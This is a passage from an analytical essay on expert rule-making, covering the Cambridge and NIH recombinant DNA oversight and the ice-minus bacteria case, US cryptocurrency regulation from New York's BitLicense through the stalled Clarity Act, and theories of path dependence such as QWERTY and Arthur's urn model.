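In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a different group of people considered the same problem. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for recombinant DNA work, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that its scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council paused the work and appointed a review board of local residents, including a nun, an engineer, a community activist, an infectious disease doctor, and Krimsky, who later wrote the best-known critical history of Asilomar.

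The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel prize-winning biologist who opposed the research. In January 1977 it recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, by a reporter who had attended Asilomar, describes the result simply as adopting the federal guidelines as a city ordinance.

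Ordinary residents evidently could learn enough about the subject to reach a sober decision, which many scientists had doubted. But they did not discover that the guidelines overrated the danger. They accepted the federal ranking of experiments and, if anything, tightened it. Their agreement with the NIH is only weak evidence that the ranking was right, because they started from the NIH's document and heard many of the same experts. By the statistical argument about overlapping opinions, the board added less than one independent opinion.

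Cambridge did notice a gap in the guidelines. Its ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money, and the city inspected laboratories. Both measures concerned accountability, which a resident living next to a laboratory may well judge better than the person who runs it.

The ordinance did not drive the industry away, although some scientists had moved their work elsewhere during the dispute. Scheffler (2025) argues that the local rules around Boston helped commercial biotechnology grow there. This is plausible because a company that knows the rules can plan a building, but the rules were not the only cause, since the area also had Harvard and MIT.

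Other towns held similar debates, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Berg credited this to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of shares, but that sale took place in 1980, after the bills had failed. Xconomy pointed instead to a feud between two House committee chairmen.

### The committee before and after 1978

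The NIH's advisory committee started as a panel of scientists with one or two outsiders. At the end of 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, expanded it to 25 members and added people from law, public health and other fields. Krimsky joined, as did Richard Goldstein, the Harvard scientist who had led the 1975 petition against the weak draft.

The public members did not hold up research. After they joined, the committee loosened the guidelines faster than before, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. But by the time they joined, the Falmouth evidence was available, the new guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and the threat of a federal law had faded. The earlier, narrower committee might have moved just as fast in those conditions.

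Public members may have made it politically easier to relax the rules. Scientists who say a danger was exaggerated have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it is easier to believe when a former critic agrees. Walters thinks people came to see the enlarged committee as representing the range of public opinion.

The new committee and some of Asilomar's organisers disagreed most visibly in 1980 and 1981, when those organisers wanted to make the remaining guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the guidelines mandatory but relaxed them further. There has been no accident that would show which side was right.

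### Ice-minus bacteria

The enlarged committee still knew little about ecology. This hardly mattered while engineered organisms stayed indoors, and the 1976 guidelines had banned their deliberate release. But the 1978 revision let the NIH director make exceptions on the committee's advice.

Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, asked for one in September 1982. Some bacteria that live on leaves, notably *Pseudomonas syringae*, make a protein on which ice crystals form. Without these bacteria, water in a plant can cool several degrees below freezing before it turns to ice. The two scientists had deleted the gene for the protein and wanted to spray the "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants, where they might crowd out the ordinary kind and prevent frost damage.

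At its October meeting the advisory committee questioned the number of sites, the lack of information and the possible effects on rainfall, since bacteria that form ice may help clouds produce rain. It voted 7 to 5 in favour, with two abstentions, and the NIH director postponed a decision. Lindow and Panopoulos then proposed one site instead of six. In April 1983 the committee approved the test 19 to 0, and the director agreed.

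Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had opposed genetic engineering since the 1970s, sued through his Foundation on Economic Trends. US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, and he argued that the NIH had not done so. A federal judge stopped the experiment in May 1984. On 27 February 1985, an appeals court in Washington upheld that order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*.

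The appeals court objected that the committee had noted how few bacteria were likely to leave the field and survive, but had never considered what those few might do. An ecologist would have asked that question almost by habit, because an introduced species can start from a few individuals and multiply. Frances Sharples, an ecologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had made the comparison with introduced species in the NIH's own technical bulletin in 1983. The court did not find the bacteria dangerous, and it also lifted a wider ban that had stopped the NIH from approving any other releases.

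Lindow's team sprayed its potatoes in April 1987, days after a company had tested similar bacteria on strawberries. Monitoring found little spread and no harm. The committee's conclusion therefore appears to have been right, although it had skipped a step. An ecologist would probably have caught the omission before a court did, saved the researchers some of the delay and still recommended the test.

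The case also shows that a vague call for breadth can accomplish little. By 1983 the committee was much more diverse than the group at Asilomar, but it needed a particular kind of scientist more than it needed another lawyer. It still voted unanimously without asking where stray bacteria might go.

### Was the narrow agenda worth it?

Berg and Baltimore believed that Asilomar succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They contrasted it with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people who disagreed about when life begins could not agree on anything. Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge the conference by the harms that did not appear or the benefits that came later, because the participants knew about neither.

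The loosening of the rules supports their case. The organisers had called the first rules provisional and asked for a permanent committee to revise them, and the rules did change as evidence came in. Few groups that write a field's first rules do as much. But the revision began late, and it depended on a committee that the government had broadened under pressure from the people Asilomar had left out.

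Krimsky complained that the scientists came from too few fields, mostly ones that stood to gain from the research. He suggested seeking out experts in infectious disease, occupational health and the environment, though he admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. His argument is strongest where he names a missing skill and weaker on public participation, at least as a way to correct technical mistakes, given what happened in Cambridge.

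Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, grants that self-regulation can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but argues that it has ended in distrust. Berg, by contrast, believed that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. There is some evidence for both views, since reporters praised the scientists in 1975 and angry residents filled Cambridge city hall a year later. Nobody has shown how people would have reacted to a more open process, which would have publicised the same frightening possibilities sooner.

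Cobb is most persuasive on the patent, where the organisers did not tell people a fact they needed. His complaint about weapons and human genetics is harder to turn into a better rule. A longer agenda might have produced wiser discussion, but it might also have left the NIH without any guidelines to adopt the next morning.

### The Coordinated Framework

The ice-minus case had shown that the NIH, which existed to fund medical research, was badly placed to regulate farms and factories. In June 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture plants and their pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency microbes used as pesticides or for other industrial purposes. The White House decided that existing laws were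 enough and that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics, not by how it was made.

This put ecological questions before agencies that employed people to answer them, but the agencies did not work together smoothly. Fredrickson reports that by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend meetings of the agencies' coordinating committee until the committee was reformed.

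Relying on old laws also produced odd results. The Department of Agriculture controlled engineered crops through its power over plant pests, which worked because many developers used DNA from a bacterium that causes plant tumours. A developer who avoided such DNA could escape the department's oversight, and for this reason the department decided in 2011 that it had no authority over an engineered lawn grass. A 2020 rule was meant to replace this approach, but a federal court in California struck it down in December 2024, and the older rules returned.

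The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017, and it was still in place in 2025. The NIH guidelines also remain, in a much looser form. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that the safety protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force in the United States.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy held another meeting at Asilomar, with about 300 people from six continents. They deliberately invited the kinds of people Berg had not, including social scientists, Indigenous representatives, activists for and against engineered crops, and researchers from China and the Global South. About a fifth of the participants were young researchers. The agenda ran from biological weapons to public control of biotechnology.

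The participants did not try to agree on a single statement, and they soon found that they could not agree on one for each of the five themes either. They instead wrote shorter documents called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10% of participants endorsed. An entreaty could therefore be published without the support of up to 90% of participants, and two contradictory ones could both qualify. A participant wrote in NC State's account that no consensus emerged.

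Cobb, who attended, found the entreaties on the economy and social justice less detailed than those on specific dangers, which included calls to condemn biological weapons again and to ban or tightly control "mirror life". These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, and people and animals might have no defence against them. The participants could not agree on using genetic engineering in conservation, for example to bring back extinct animals, so they set out both sides and hoped for a compromise later.

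The results don't prove that a broad group cannot agree, because the participants in 2025 lacked three things the scientists had in 1975: a single decision to make, a moratorium they wanted to end, and an agency waiting for their answer. A more diverse group with a single question and a deadline might have done better, as the Cambridge board did.

Broader participation did not prevent gaps either. The participants again did not discuss human genetic engineering. They also did not discuss gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population and could wipe out malarial mosquitoes in a region. They spent little time on experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although these are the subject of one of the most bitter disputes in biology and the organisers had specifically suggested the topic.

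## Did the experts' interests bend the rules? Cryptocurrency, 2013 to 2026

Money played a small part in the argument over recombinant DNA, apart from one undisclosed patent. The rules for cryptocurrency, however, were about money, and many of the people who understood the technology owned tokens, sold them or advised companies that did.

A token is a transferable entry in a shared digital record called a blockchain. American law had no category for it. If a token is money, a company that moves it for customers needs state licences and must report suspicious payments. If it is a commodity, like wheat or gold, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures contracts on its price but can do little about ordinary buying and selling except pursue fraud. If it is a security, like a company share, the seller must usually register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)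 and publish facts about the business. The same token can fit more than one of these descriptions, so classifying it also decided which agency would be in charge.

### New York's BitLicense

New York wrote the country's first full set of cryptocurrency rules. Benjamin Lawsky, a former prosecutor who ran the state's Department of Financial Services, held hearings in January 2014 and proposed a licence that July. Davis Polk's *New York's Proposed BitLicense Regime* (2014) gives his department's reasons: criminals had used virtual currency to launder money, and the exchange Mt. Gox had failed after losing customers' bitcoin worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

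Financial regulators, not bitcoin companies, wrote the rule. According to the law firm Dorsey (2014), Lawsky wanted to bring virtual currency into line with the existing rules for banks and other financial firms. If that way of thinking caused errors, people with the same training would share them, and the errors would tend to make the rule too strict for a company with six employees.

The department received 3,746 comments. LexBlog reports that many came from individuals who had used a short form published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Copies of the same letter add little information, and the detailed comments were more useful. Circle, a bitcoin company, called some of the proposed rules "nearly impossible to comply with" and said it would have to leave New York if they took effect unchanged, according to Cryptonewz (2014). Others complained about the cost,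 the intrusion into customers' privacy and the attempt to regulate companies outside the state. Digital Transactions' *Commentators Want New York's BitLicense To Be Clear* reports that payment firms wanted clearer definitions and more exemptions.

At least one prominent commenter, Manhattan district attorney Cyrus Vance, feared that the rule was too weak. He worried that licensed companies would escape the penalties in the state's banking law, according to National Law Review's *NYS Department of Financial Services (DFS) Publishes All BitLicense Comments*.

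The department revised its draft twice and published the final rule in June 2015. It exempted people who only write software, which was one of the critics' main requests. Companies then had until 10 August to apply or stop serving New Yorkers. That week Fortune (2015) named ten that had left, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, and said its list was incomplete. By October 2016 a lawyer who specialised in digital currency counted at least fifteen that were avoiding the state. Fortune (2016) reported that an application cost $5,000 to file and could run to 500 pages.

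The department granted only four licences in nearly three years. It granted a fifth in May 2018, two days after Erik Voorhees, the head of an exchange that had left the state, called the BitLicense "an absolute failure" at a conference. The Block's *Mastercard secures New York State BitLicense* (2026) puts the total since 2015 at about forty. More companies than that can operate in New York, because some use a state banking charter instead, and since 2020 a newcomer can get a conditional licence by working with an established licensee.

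### Too strict, too lenient, or both

The departures show that the rule was burdensome, but not that it was wrong, because any rule that keeps out companies that can't protect their customers' money will impose some burden. Supporters of the BitLicense often point out that FTX, the exchange whose collapse in 2022 left customers short of billions of dollars, never had a New York licence for its American business and did not serve New Yorkers. But a rule that turns away most applicants will turn away most of the frauds along with sound companies, and the BitLicense also drove out Kraken, which is still in business.

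There is better evidence that New York supervised its licensees too loosely. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found "limited assurance" that the department was properly granting licences and overseeing the companies that held them, Blockworks reports. Genesis Global Trading, which received the fifth licence, gave it up in January 2024 and paid an $8 million penalty after the department found serious faults in its controls against money laundering and hacking. The long and difficult application had not prevented these faults. A rule can evidently be too strict with applicants and too lenient once they have a licence, and the commenters of 2014 had mostly argued about the requirements for getting one.

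Voorhees had made the more specific objection that the rule forced companies to collect personal information, which would attract hackers. In May 2025 Coinbase, another licensee, disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers to copy the records of almost 70,000 customers. Voorhees had predicted the problem and his reasoning held up, but federal law against money laundering already required exchanges to identify their customers, so New York could not have removed the danger by writing a different rule.

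On the first of the three questions, the BitLicense was probably wrong in parts. Qualified people objected at the time, though they disagreed about which way it erred and most had money at stake. The rule has also lasted, and state legislators now want to strengthen it. A bill introduced in June 2025 would write a virtual currency licence into statute, and another, described in Crowell's *Proposed NY Legislation May Mean Potential Criminal Charges for Unlicensed Crypto Firms* (2026), would make it a crime to operate without one.

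Lawsky left office within weeks of finishing the rule and started a consulting firm. In November 2017 he joined the board of Ripple, a payments company that had commented on his draft in 2014 and received its licence in 2016, after he had left.

An official who hopes for an industry job has a reason to write complicated rules, as well as the lenient ones people usually suspect, because a complicated rule raises the market value of the person who wrote it. The strictness of the BitLicense therefore doesn't rule out self-interest on Lawsky's part. His later job doesn't prove it either, since companies hire former regulators for their knowledge and connections even when those officials were tough on them.

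The case for capture fails by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires proof that an industry intended and caused a shift in policy. The early licensees did gain. *Chambers' Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* compares the licence to a Michelin star, and the licence is the kind of barrier to competitors that Stigler described. But Circle, the first company to get one, had argued against the requirement and threatened to leave the state rather than comply.

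### The speech about ether

Three years after New York finished its rule, the SEC still had no rule for tokens. Its officials applied the 1946 Supreme Court decision *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove to hotel guests and offered to tend the trees. The court held that the company was selling securities. Under the *Howey* test, a deal is an investment contract, and so a security, when people put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others.

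On 14 June 2018 William Hinman, director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in San Francisco. *Declaration of Ladan F. Stewart* (Stewart, 2022) put the text of the speech before a court. Hinman argued that a token is only computer code, just as an orange grove is only land, but that the way someone sells it can make the sale a securities offering. The law requires sellers to publish information because buyers depend on them. He argued that once a network is "sufficiently decentralized", buyers no longer rely on the work of any person or group, so there is nobody to publish the information and less reason to want it.

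Hinman said that bitcoin had reached that point. He added that, leaving aside the original fundraising, current sales of ether were not securities transactions either. Ether is the token of Ethereum, a network that runs programs and records payments. Hinman listed questions to ask about other tokens, such as whether a promoter still held a large stake or had raised more money than the network needed. He did not say how many of these questions a token had to answer satisfactorily.

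The commission never voted on any of this, and Hinman described it as his own view. But companies had few other statements to go on, so they treated it as a guide.

### Objections inside the agency

In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple for selling $1.3 billion of a token called XRP without registering it. Ripple replied that the agency had never made the law clear, and asked for the drafts of Hinman's speech. The SEC resisted for a long time, telling the court that the 64 drafts were irrelevant because market participants had never seen them, and that they contained confidential legal advice. According to an SEC (2022) letter, dozens of the agency's lawyers had helped write and edit the speech, which Hinman had called his personal view. The drafts became public in June 2023.

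Axios' *SEC officials expressed concern about digital assets policy messaging in 2018* (2023) reports that Hinman ignored repeated warnings that his analysis had no basis in law. The officials' comments are milder and differ from one another. The SEC general counsel's office had reservations about mentioning ether at all, because a direct statement would make it hard for the agency to change its position later. Valerie Szczepanik, an SEC official who worked on digital assets, thought less detail would be better.

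Officials in the trading and markets division had nearly the opposite worry. Blockworks' *SEC officials pushed Hinman to clarify ETH wasn't a security* quotes a comment that the draft was "likely to create more confusion" because it implied a conclusion about ether without stating it. Cryptonewz (2023) reports that two days before the speech, the division's director, Brett Redfearn, told Hinman either to say plainly that ether was not a security or to use the wording he had used for bitcoin.

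Hinman did both in the final text, which has a plain statement about current sales of ether followed by the sentence about disclosure that he had applied to bitcoin. He therefore took one division's advice and rejected the general counsel's.

The most important comment was about a gap in the law. If a token stops being a security once its network is decentralised, its buyers lose the protection of registration, and there may be no other agency with the power to replace it. Officials compared such tokens to medicine and credit cards, which are not securities but may still need regulation. Hinman's speech did not address this gap.

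Two of these warnings held up. In 2023 the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, declined to tell Congress whether ether was a security, and his staff spent over a year investigating Ethereum before closing the inquiry in June 2024 without charges. The speech did not bind the agency, but it made any other position awkward. The gap remained too, and Congress was still trying to fill it in 2026.

It is harder to say whether Hinman was wrong about ether itself, because no court ever ruled on the point in an SEC case against Ethereum's founders. Some critics of the speech think he was too lenient to ether, which its founders had sold to the public to raise money. Others think that by sparing ether he left the sellers of similar tokens exposed to lawsuits for doing much the same thing. The second of the three questions also fits this case badly, because insiders spotted the faults, and outsiders could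 not read what those insiders had written until five years later.

### The conflict-of-interest allegations

Before joining the SEC, Hinman was a partner at the law firm Simpson Thacher, which still paid him a pension. The firm belonged to a group that promoted Ethereum. The SEC's ethics office told him to stay out of matters that could affect the firm and not to meet its lawyers, but he met one of its partners several times. Empower Oversight (2022), a group that supports whistleblowers, asked the SEC's inspector general to investigate.

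The inspector general's report is dated December 2024. A published summary, SEC OIG's *Former Division Director failed to file ethics form* (2025), doesn't name the director, but the facts match. The director disclosed his financial interest when he joined and took the steps ethics officials prescribed, but he failed to file one form about the speech. Investigators found no evidence that his remarks had a direct and predictable effect on his finances or that he made them for personal gain.

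Empower Oversight (2025) obtained the full report and complained that the investigators had looked only for crimes. That is partly unfair, since by the group's own account the investigators also found that Hinman had followed the ethics rules in preparing the speech. The group's stronger criticism is that they never examined the broader pattern of cases the agency chose to bring, or the interests of other senior officials.

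The pension is weak evidence of a motive, because it had been adjusted to a fixed amount before the speech and would not have grown with the firm's profits. Hinman could still have been influenced by friendship or professional loyalty. After leaving the SEC, he returned to Simpson Thacher and became an adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large cryptocurrency investments, but neither move shows what he was thinking in 2018.

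<br>

A more ordinary problem is where Hinman got his facts. He planned a call with Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, to confirm how the foundation behind the network operated. It was sensible to ask Buterin, but he could hardly be neutral about how much Ethereum still depended on him. Academic computer scientists could have provided a useful check by estimating how widely the operation of the network and the ownership of its tokens were distributed.

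Carpenter and Moss would probably call the allegation unproved. One part of the industry plausibly benefited, but there is no evidence that anyone there changed the outcome. The old statute is a simpler explanation for most of it. The law was built around companies that publish accounts and gives no guidance for cases where there is no company, and an honest lawyer might well have reached Hinman's answer. Party politics explains little, because the SEC sued Ripple while a chairman appointed by President Trump was still in office, and the agency's harshest period came later under a Democrat.

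### What FTX wanted in 2022

Hinman's gap was an opportunity for the CFTC. In August 2022 Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have let the CFTC regulate the ordinary trading of digital commodities, including bitcoin and ether. Exchanges would have had to register, keep customers' assets separate from their own, manage conflicts of interest and pay fees to fund the agency's new work.

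The best-known supporter was Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX. A lobbyist for the Blockchain Association, a trade group, told The Daily Hodl (2022) that Bankman-Fried had personally lobbied in Washington more than any other chief executive in any industry. Cryptonewz (2022) reports that he had given $5.2 million to support Joe Biden's 2020 presidential campaign and about $40 million, mostly for Democrats, before the 2022 elections. Prosecutors later said he had paid for political donations with customers' money.

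FTX also hired people who had worked at the CFTC. Mark Wetjen, its head of policy in the United States, had been a CFTC commissioner and briefly its acting chairman. Ryne Miller, general counsel of FTX's American company, had been a legal adviser to Gensler when Gensler ran the CFTC. Few people understand how the agency works, and an exchange with business before the agency has a legitimate reason to employ some of them. But each one who joins a company leaves Congress with one fewer independent expert to consult.

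FTX wanted a federal licence and a regulator other than the SEC. The CFTC was much smaller and had a reputation for being easier to deal with. FTX was separately asking the CFTC for permission to offer customers risky trades with borrowed money, without the brokers who normally stand between customers and the exchange.

### The quarrel within the industry

Other people in cryptocurrency opposed the bill while Bankman-Fried was still one of the most admired men in the business. Many of them worked on decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which people trade through software on a blockchain instead of through a company. They feared that the bill's definitions would require such software to register the way an exchange does. If nobody ran the software, nobody could register it, and customers would have to go back to companies like FTX.

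The Block's *DeFi advocates push back against FTX-backed crypto bill* describes the advocates' efforts to delay the bill until the following year. In October 2022 the lawyer Gabriel Shapiro posted a leaked draft online. The sponsors had softened some of the disputed wording, according to Blockworks' *Leaked Draft of US Congress' 'DeFi Killer' Bill Sparks Debate*, but an organisation that funds cryptocurrency start-ups said projects would still have to give up decentralisation. Bankman-Fried said the bill would protect customers without endangering DeFi. Voorhees, the critic of the BitLicense, debated him online at the end of the month.

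FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, take billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The critics said that the bill would favour exchanges over software, and most of them had their own businesses to protect. Judging by their dated statements, they deserve credit for noticing a flaw in the definitions, but not for foreseeing the fraud, because they did not say that FTX was stealing.

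The bill would have banned what FTX was secretly doing. Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says* reports that Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, told senators in December that the bill could have prevented the collapse. His claim has some support, because FTX owned one business that the CFTC already regulated, and customers' money there was safe. But most of the losses were at FTX's main exchange in the Bahamas, which did not officially accept Americans and might never have registered. Behnam was also arguing for a bill that would enlarge his agency.

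Bankman-Fried supported a rule that he was already breaking. He may have thought that he could repay the money before anyone checked, or that a strict American regulator would hurt his rivals more than his offshore exchange. After the collapse, he told a Vox reporter that his kind words about regulation had been mostly public relations.

Of the three episodes, this one has the best evidence that a company tried to shape a rule for its own benefit, but the bill expired with that Congress in January 2023, so there was no policy outcome. The last of the three questions therefore doesn't arise, and Carpenter and Moss's test can be applied only as far as intent.

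Rivalry in Washington also explains much of the bill's content. The Senate's agriculture committee oversees the CFTC, because futures trading began with crops, while the banking committee oversees the SEC. Stabenow and Boozman led the agriculture committee, so their bill was likely to give power to the CFTC with or without FTX. Stabenow denied that the bill would make the CFTC the main cryptocurrency regulator, and told a hearing after FTX collapsed that no single regulator had the expertise to oversee the whole industry.

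### The reversal of 2025

American policy changed quickly after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The SEC set up a Crypto Task Force to write clearer rules. Within months, the SEC had dropped or paused most of its lawsuits against cryptocurrency companies, including the one against Coinbase, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

Congress then passed its first major cryptocurrency law, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash or safe short-term assets for each dollar of stablecoins, publish monthly reserve reports and follow anti-money-laundering laws. They may not pay holders interest. Congress settled the old question of whether a token is a security or a commodity only for stablecoins that meet these rules, by putting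 them in a new category outside both definitions in the securities and commodities laws.

The industry had wanted the law, but that alone doesn't show that it captured the lawmaking process. The reserves the law requires protect customers, and about a hundred House Democrats voted for it. The ban on interest mainly pleased the banks, which feared losing deposits, but they soon complained of a loophole that let exchanges pay rewards on stablecoins issued by someone else. Two rich and expert industries wanted different things, so this dispute wasn't the kind of thin political market Ramanna describes, where nobody informed is there to argue back. However, neither industry was there to represent depositors.

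### The market-structure bill

The Clarity Act, the broader bill that the House passed in July 2025, would decide which agency oversees everything else. In the version summarised by Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a token moves from the SEC's control to the CFTC's once someone certifies that its blockchain is "mature". This closely resembles the test that Hinman proposed in a speech seven years earlier, despite his lawyers' doubts. His idea became the basis of a bill perhaps because companies had spent those years planning around it.

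The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed support from some Democrats. In July 2026, *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026) identified three disputes blocking it: how to treat DeFi, whether anyone could pay a return on stablecoins, and what ethics rules should apply to officials. The ethics dispute was partly about Trump, whose family had gone into the cryptocurrency business. *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (Ng, 2026) reports that Republicans released a 635-page final offer on 13 September, with new ethics provisions that Trump supported. Two days later, the bill failed in a procedural vote.

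The industry's main campaign group, Fairshake, and its affiliates had meanwhile spent about $169.5 million on the November elections over the two-year cycle, according to crypto research regulation lab (2026), in *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now*. They won most of their races but lost the one that mattered most to them, against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a sceptic who had chaired the Senate's banking committee. Brown had lost his seat in 2024 after cryptocurrency groups spent roughly $40 million against him, but he won in 2026 even though they spent more than $24 million.

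Democrats took both houses, and the same newsletter predicts that Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's harshest critics, will chair the banking committee and that the bill will not pass in its current form. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing for the bill in mid-November. *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) cites an industry study that called passage possible but unlikely before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If the Senate doesn't act by then, the sponsors will have to start again.

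The defeat counts against a simple theory of capture. An industry with a lot of money, a friendly president and a majority in both houses still could not get its main bill through. But it didn't need the bill to get relief from the SEC, which could drop lawsuits on its own. Influence over an agency may be worth more than influence over Congress, though it lasts only until the next change of leadership.

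### A wider pool, or a different one?

The change at the agencies in 2025 seems to have come mostly from replacing officials. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in April 2025, had helped lead a cryptocurrency trade group's work on tokens. Michael Selig, who took over the CFTC that December, had advised cryptocurrency clients as a lawyer at Willkie before he joined the SEC's task force. Both learned about the industry by working for it, and they know it far better than most of the officials they replaced.

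The range of people consulted also widened somewhat. On 24 February 2025, for example, the task force's staff met Gottlieb, Hinkes and Verret (2025), who submitted *An Analysis of Pending Cryptocurrency Regulatory Issues Facing the SEC*. Two of the three listed university posts, and the third practised at a law firm that represents cryptocurrency companies. The task force also invited John Reed Stark, a former SEC official and a fierce critic of cryptocurrency, to speak at its first public round table. One meeting and one guest prove very little, but the task force publishes a log of its meetings, which anyone could now use to count how often the staff met people who had no cryptocurrency clients or tokens.

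Congress heard from a broader range of interests because the 60-vote rule gave banks and Democrats a way to block the bill. They used it mainly to bargain over their own concerns. None of the three disputes that stalled the bill was about whether the CFTC had enough staff to supervise thousands of tokens, a question an independent expert would probably have raised early.

If enforcement lawyers tend to be too strict and industry lawyers too lenient, a regulator who listened to both could balance one error against the other. Instead, one group of advisers has replaced the other, so companies and their customers have lived under each group's approach in turn.

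## Do early mistakes last? Internet addresses and domain names

Some early rules disappear quickly, as when the SEC dropped most of its lawsuits against cryptocurrency companies within months of a change of president. Other early choices last long after the people who made them have died. When George Stephenson built some of the first modern railways in England in the 1820s, he kept the track width he knew from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reports in *Path Dependence* that engineers have usually preferred a wider track, but over half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width.

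A railway that chose a better track width could not run its trains onto its neighbours' lines. Social scientists call this *path dependence*, the tendency of an early choice to persist because people build later choices on it. If first rules persist, a mistake by a few experts could do harm for decades. But a large committee's choice can persist too, so how long a bad rule lasts is little evidence of who wrote it.

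### Why people stay with an early choice

The economist Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the idea famous with the example of the standard English keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years improving his typewriter, until 1873. He rearranged its keys because the metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 machines with his layout in the United States, and other inventors had found ways to avoid jams. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, instructors taught it on Sholes's layout. Offices then bought the keyboard that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Rival manufacturers could rearrange their keys more cheaply than typists could retrain, so by about 1905 the main ones offered Sholes's layout.

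In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that isn't the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) lists four causes that Arthur identified (setup costs, learning, coordination and expectations) and argues that they also apply to political institutions.

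If banks must report their risks on a new form, each one buys software to fill it in and would have to pay again if the form changed. Clerks learn to complete it quickly. Auditors and other banks use the same categories, so a bank that preferred different ones would have trouble comparing its figures with theirs. Because everyone expects the form to stay, they keep buying software that fits it.

Pierson thinks bad choices are often harder to reverse in politics than in markets. A company with a poor product may lose its customers, but people usually can't switch to another regulator. Elected officials have little reason to make a change whose benefits will arrive after they leave office, and many political institutions are designed to be hard to change. Voters and officials also struggle to tell whether a policy is working. The people a rule puts in charge can use their position to protect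 it.

### The urn

A game with coloured balls shows why early events can matter so much. A large urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws one without looking, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. Before the first draw, the expected final share of red is one half. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected share rises to two thirds, because the urn then holds two red balls and one blue.

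To see why, suppose *r* of the *n* balls in the urn are red. The next ball is red with probability *r*/*n*, which raises the red share to (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Otherwise the red share falls to *r*/(*n* + 1). Weighting each result by its probability gives the expected share after the draw:

(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + ((*n* − *r*)/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*

The expected share after any draw therefore equals the share before it, so the best forecast of the final share is always the current share. The first draw moves that forecast by almost 17 percentage points. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, another red ball moves it by only half a point. If the first draw is red, red has about a three in four chance of ending with the majority.

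In this version the urn settles at a stable mix, which could be almost anything. Standards more often end with a single winner, because each person has a stronger reason to join the larger side as it grows. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) covers a more general class of urns, in which the chance of drawing a colour need not equal its share. David cites a related theorem that one colour's share will approach 100% if the advantage of being larger keeps growing without limit.

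Red is no better than blue, so nobody in this game makes a mistake. Puffert describes another of Arthur's examples, in which people do end up with the worse option. The first person to adopt technique A gets a benefit worth 10, and the benefit to later adopters rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. Each newcomer sees that A is worth at least 10 and B only 4, and picks A. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

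### When persistence counts as an error

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that such traps should be rare, because people can often profit from avoiding them. Suppose a company owned technique B in Arthur's example. After twenty adoptions, B would be worth 10, as much as A offers its first user. The company would therefore have to compensate only the first twenty users, at a total cost of about 63, and could recover the money by charging later users.

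Liebowitz and Margolis count persistence as an error only if a better option was known and worth the cost of switching. If nobody could have known of a better option, they call the result regrettable but not inefficient. Their test resembles the distinction between avoidable and unavoidable errors, but it adds a condition that the three questions leave out, which is that a worse rule must also be worth changing.

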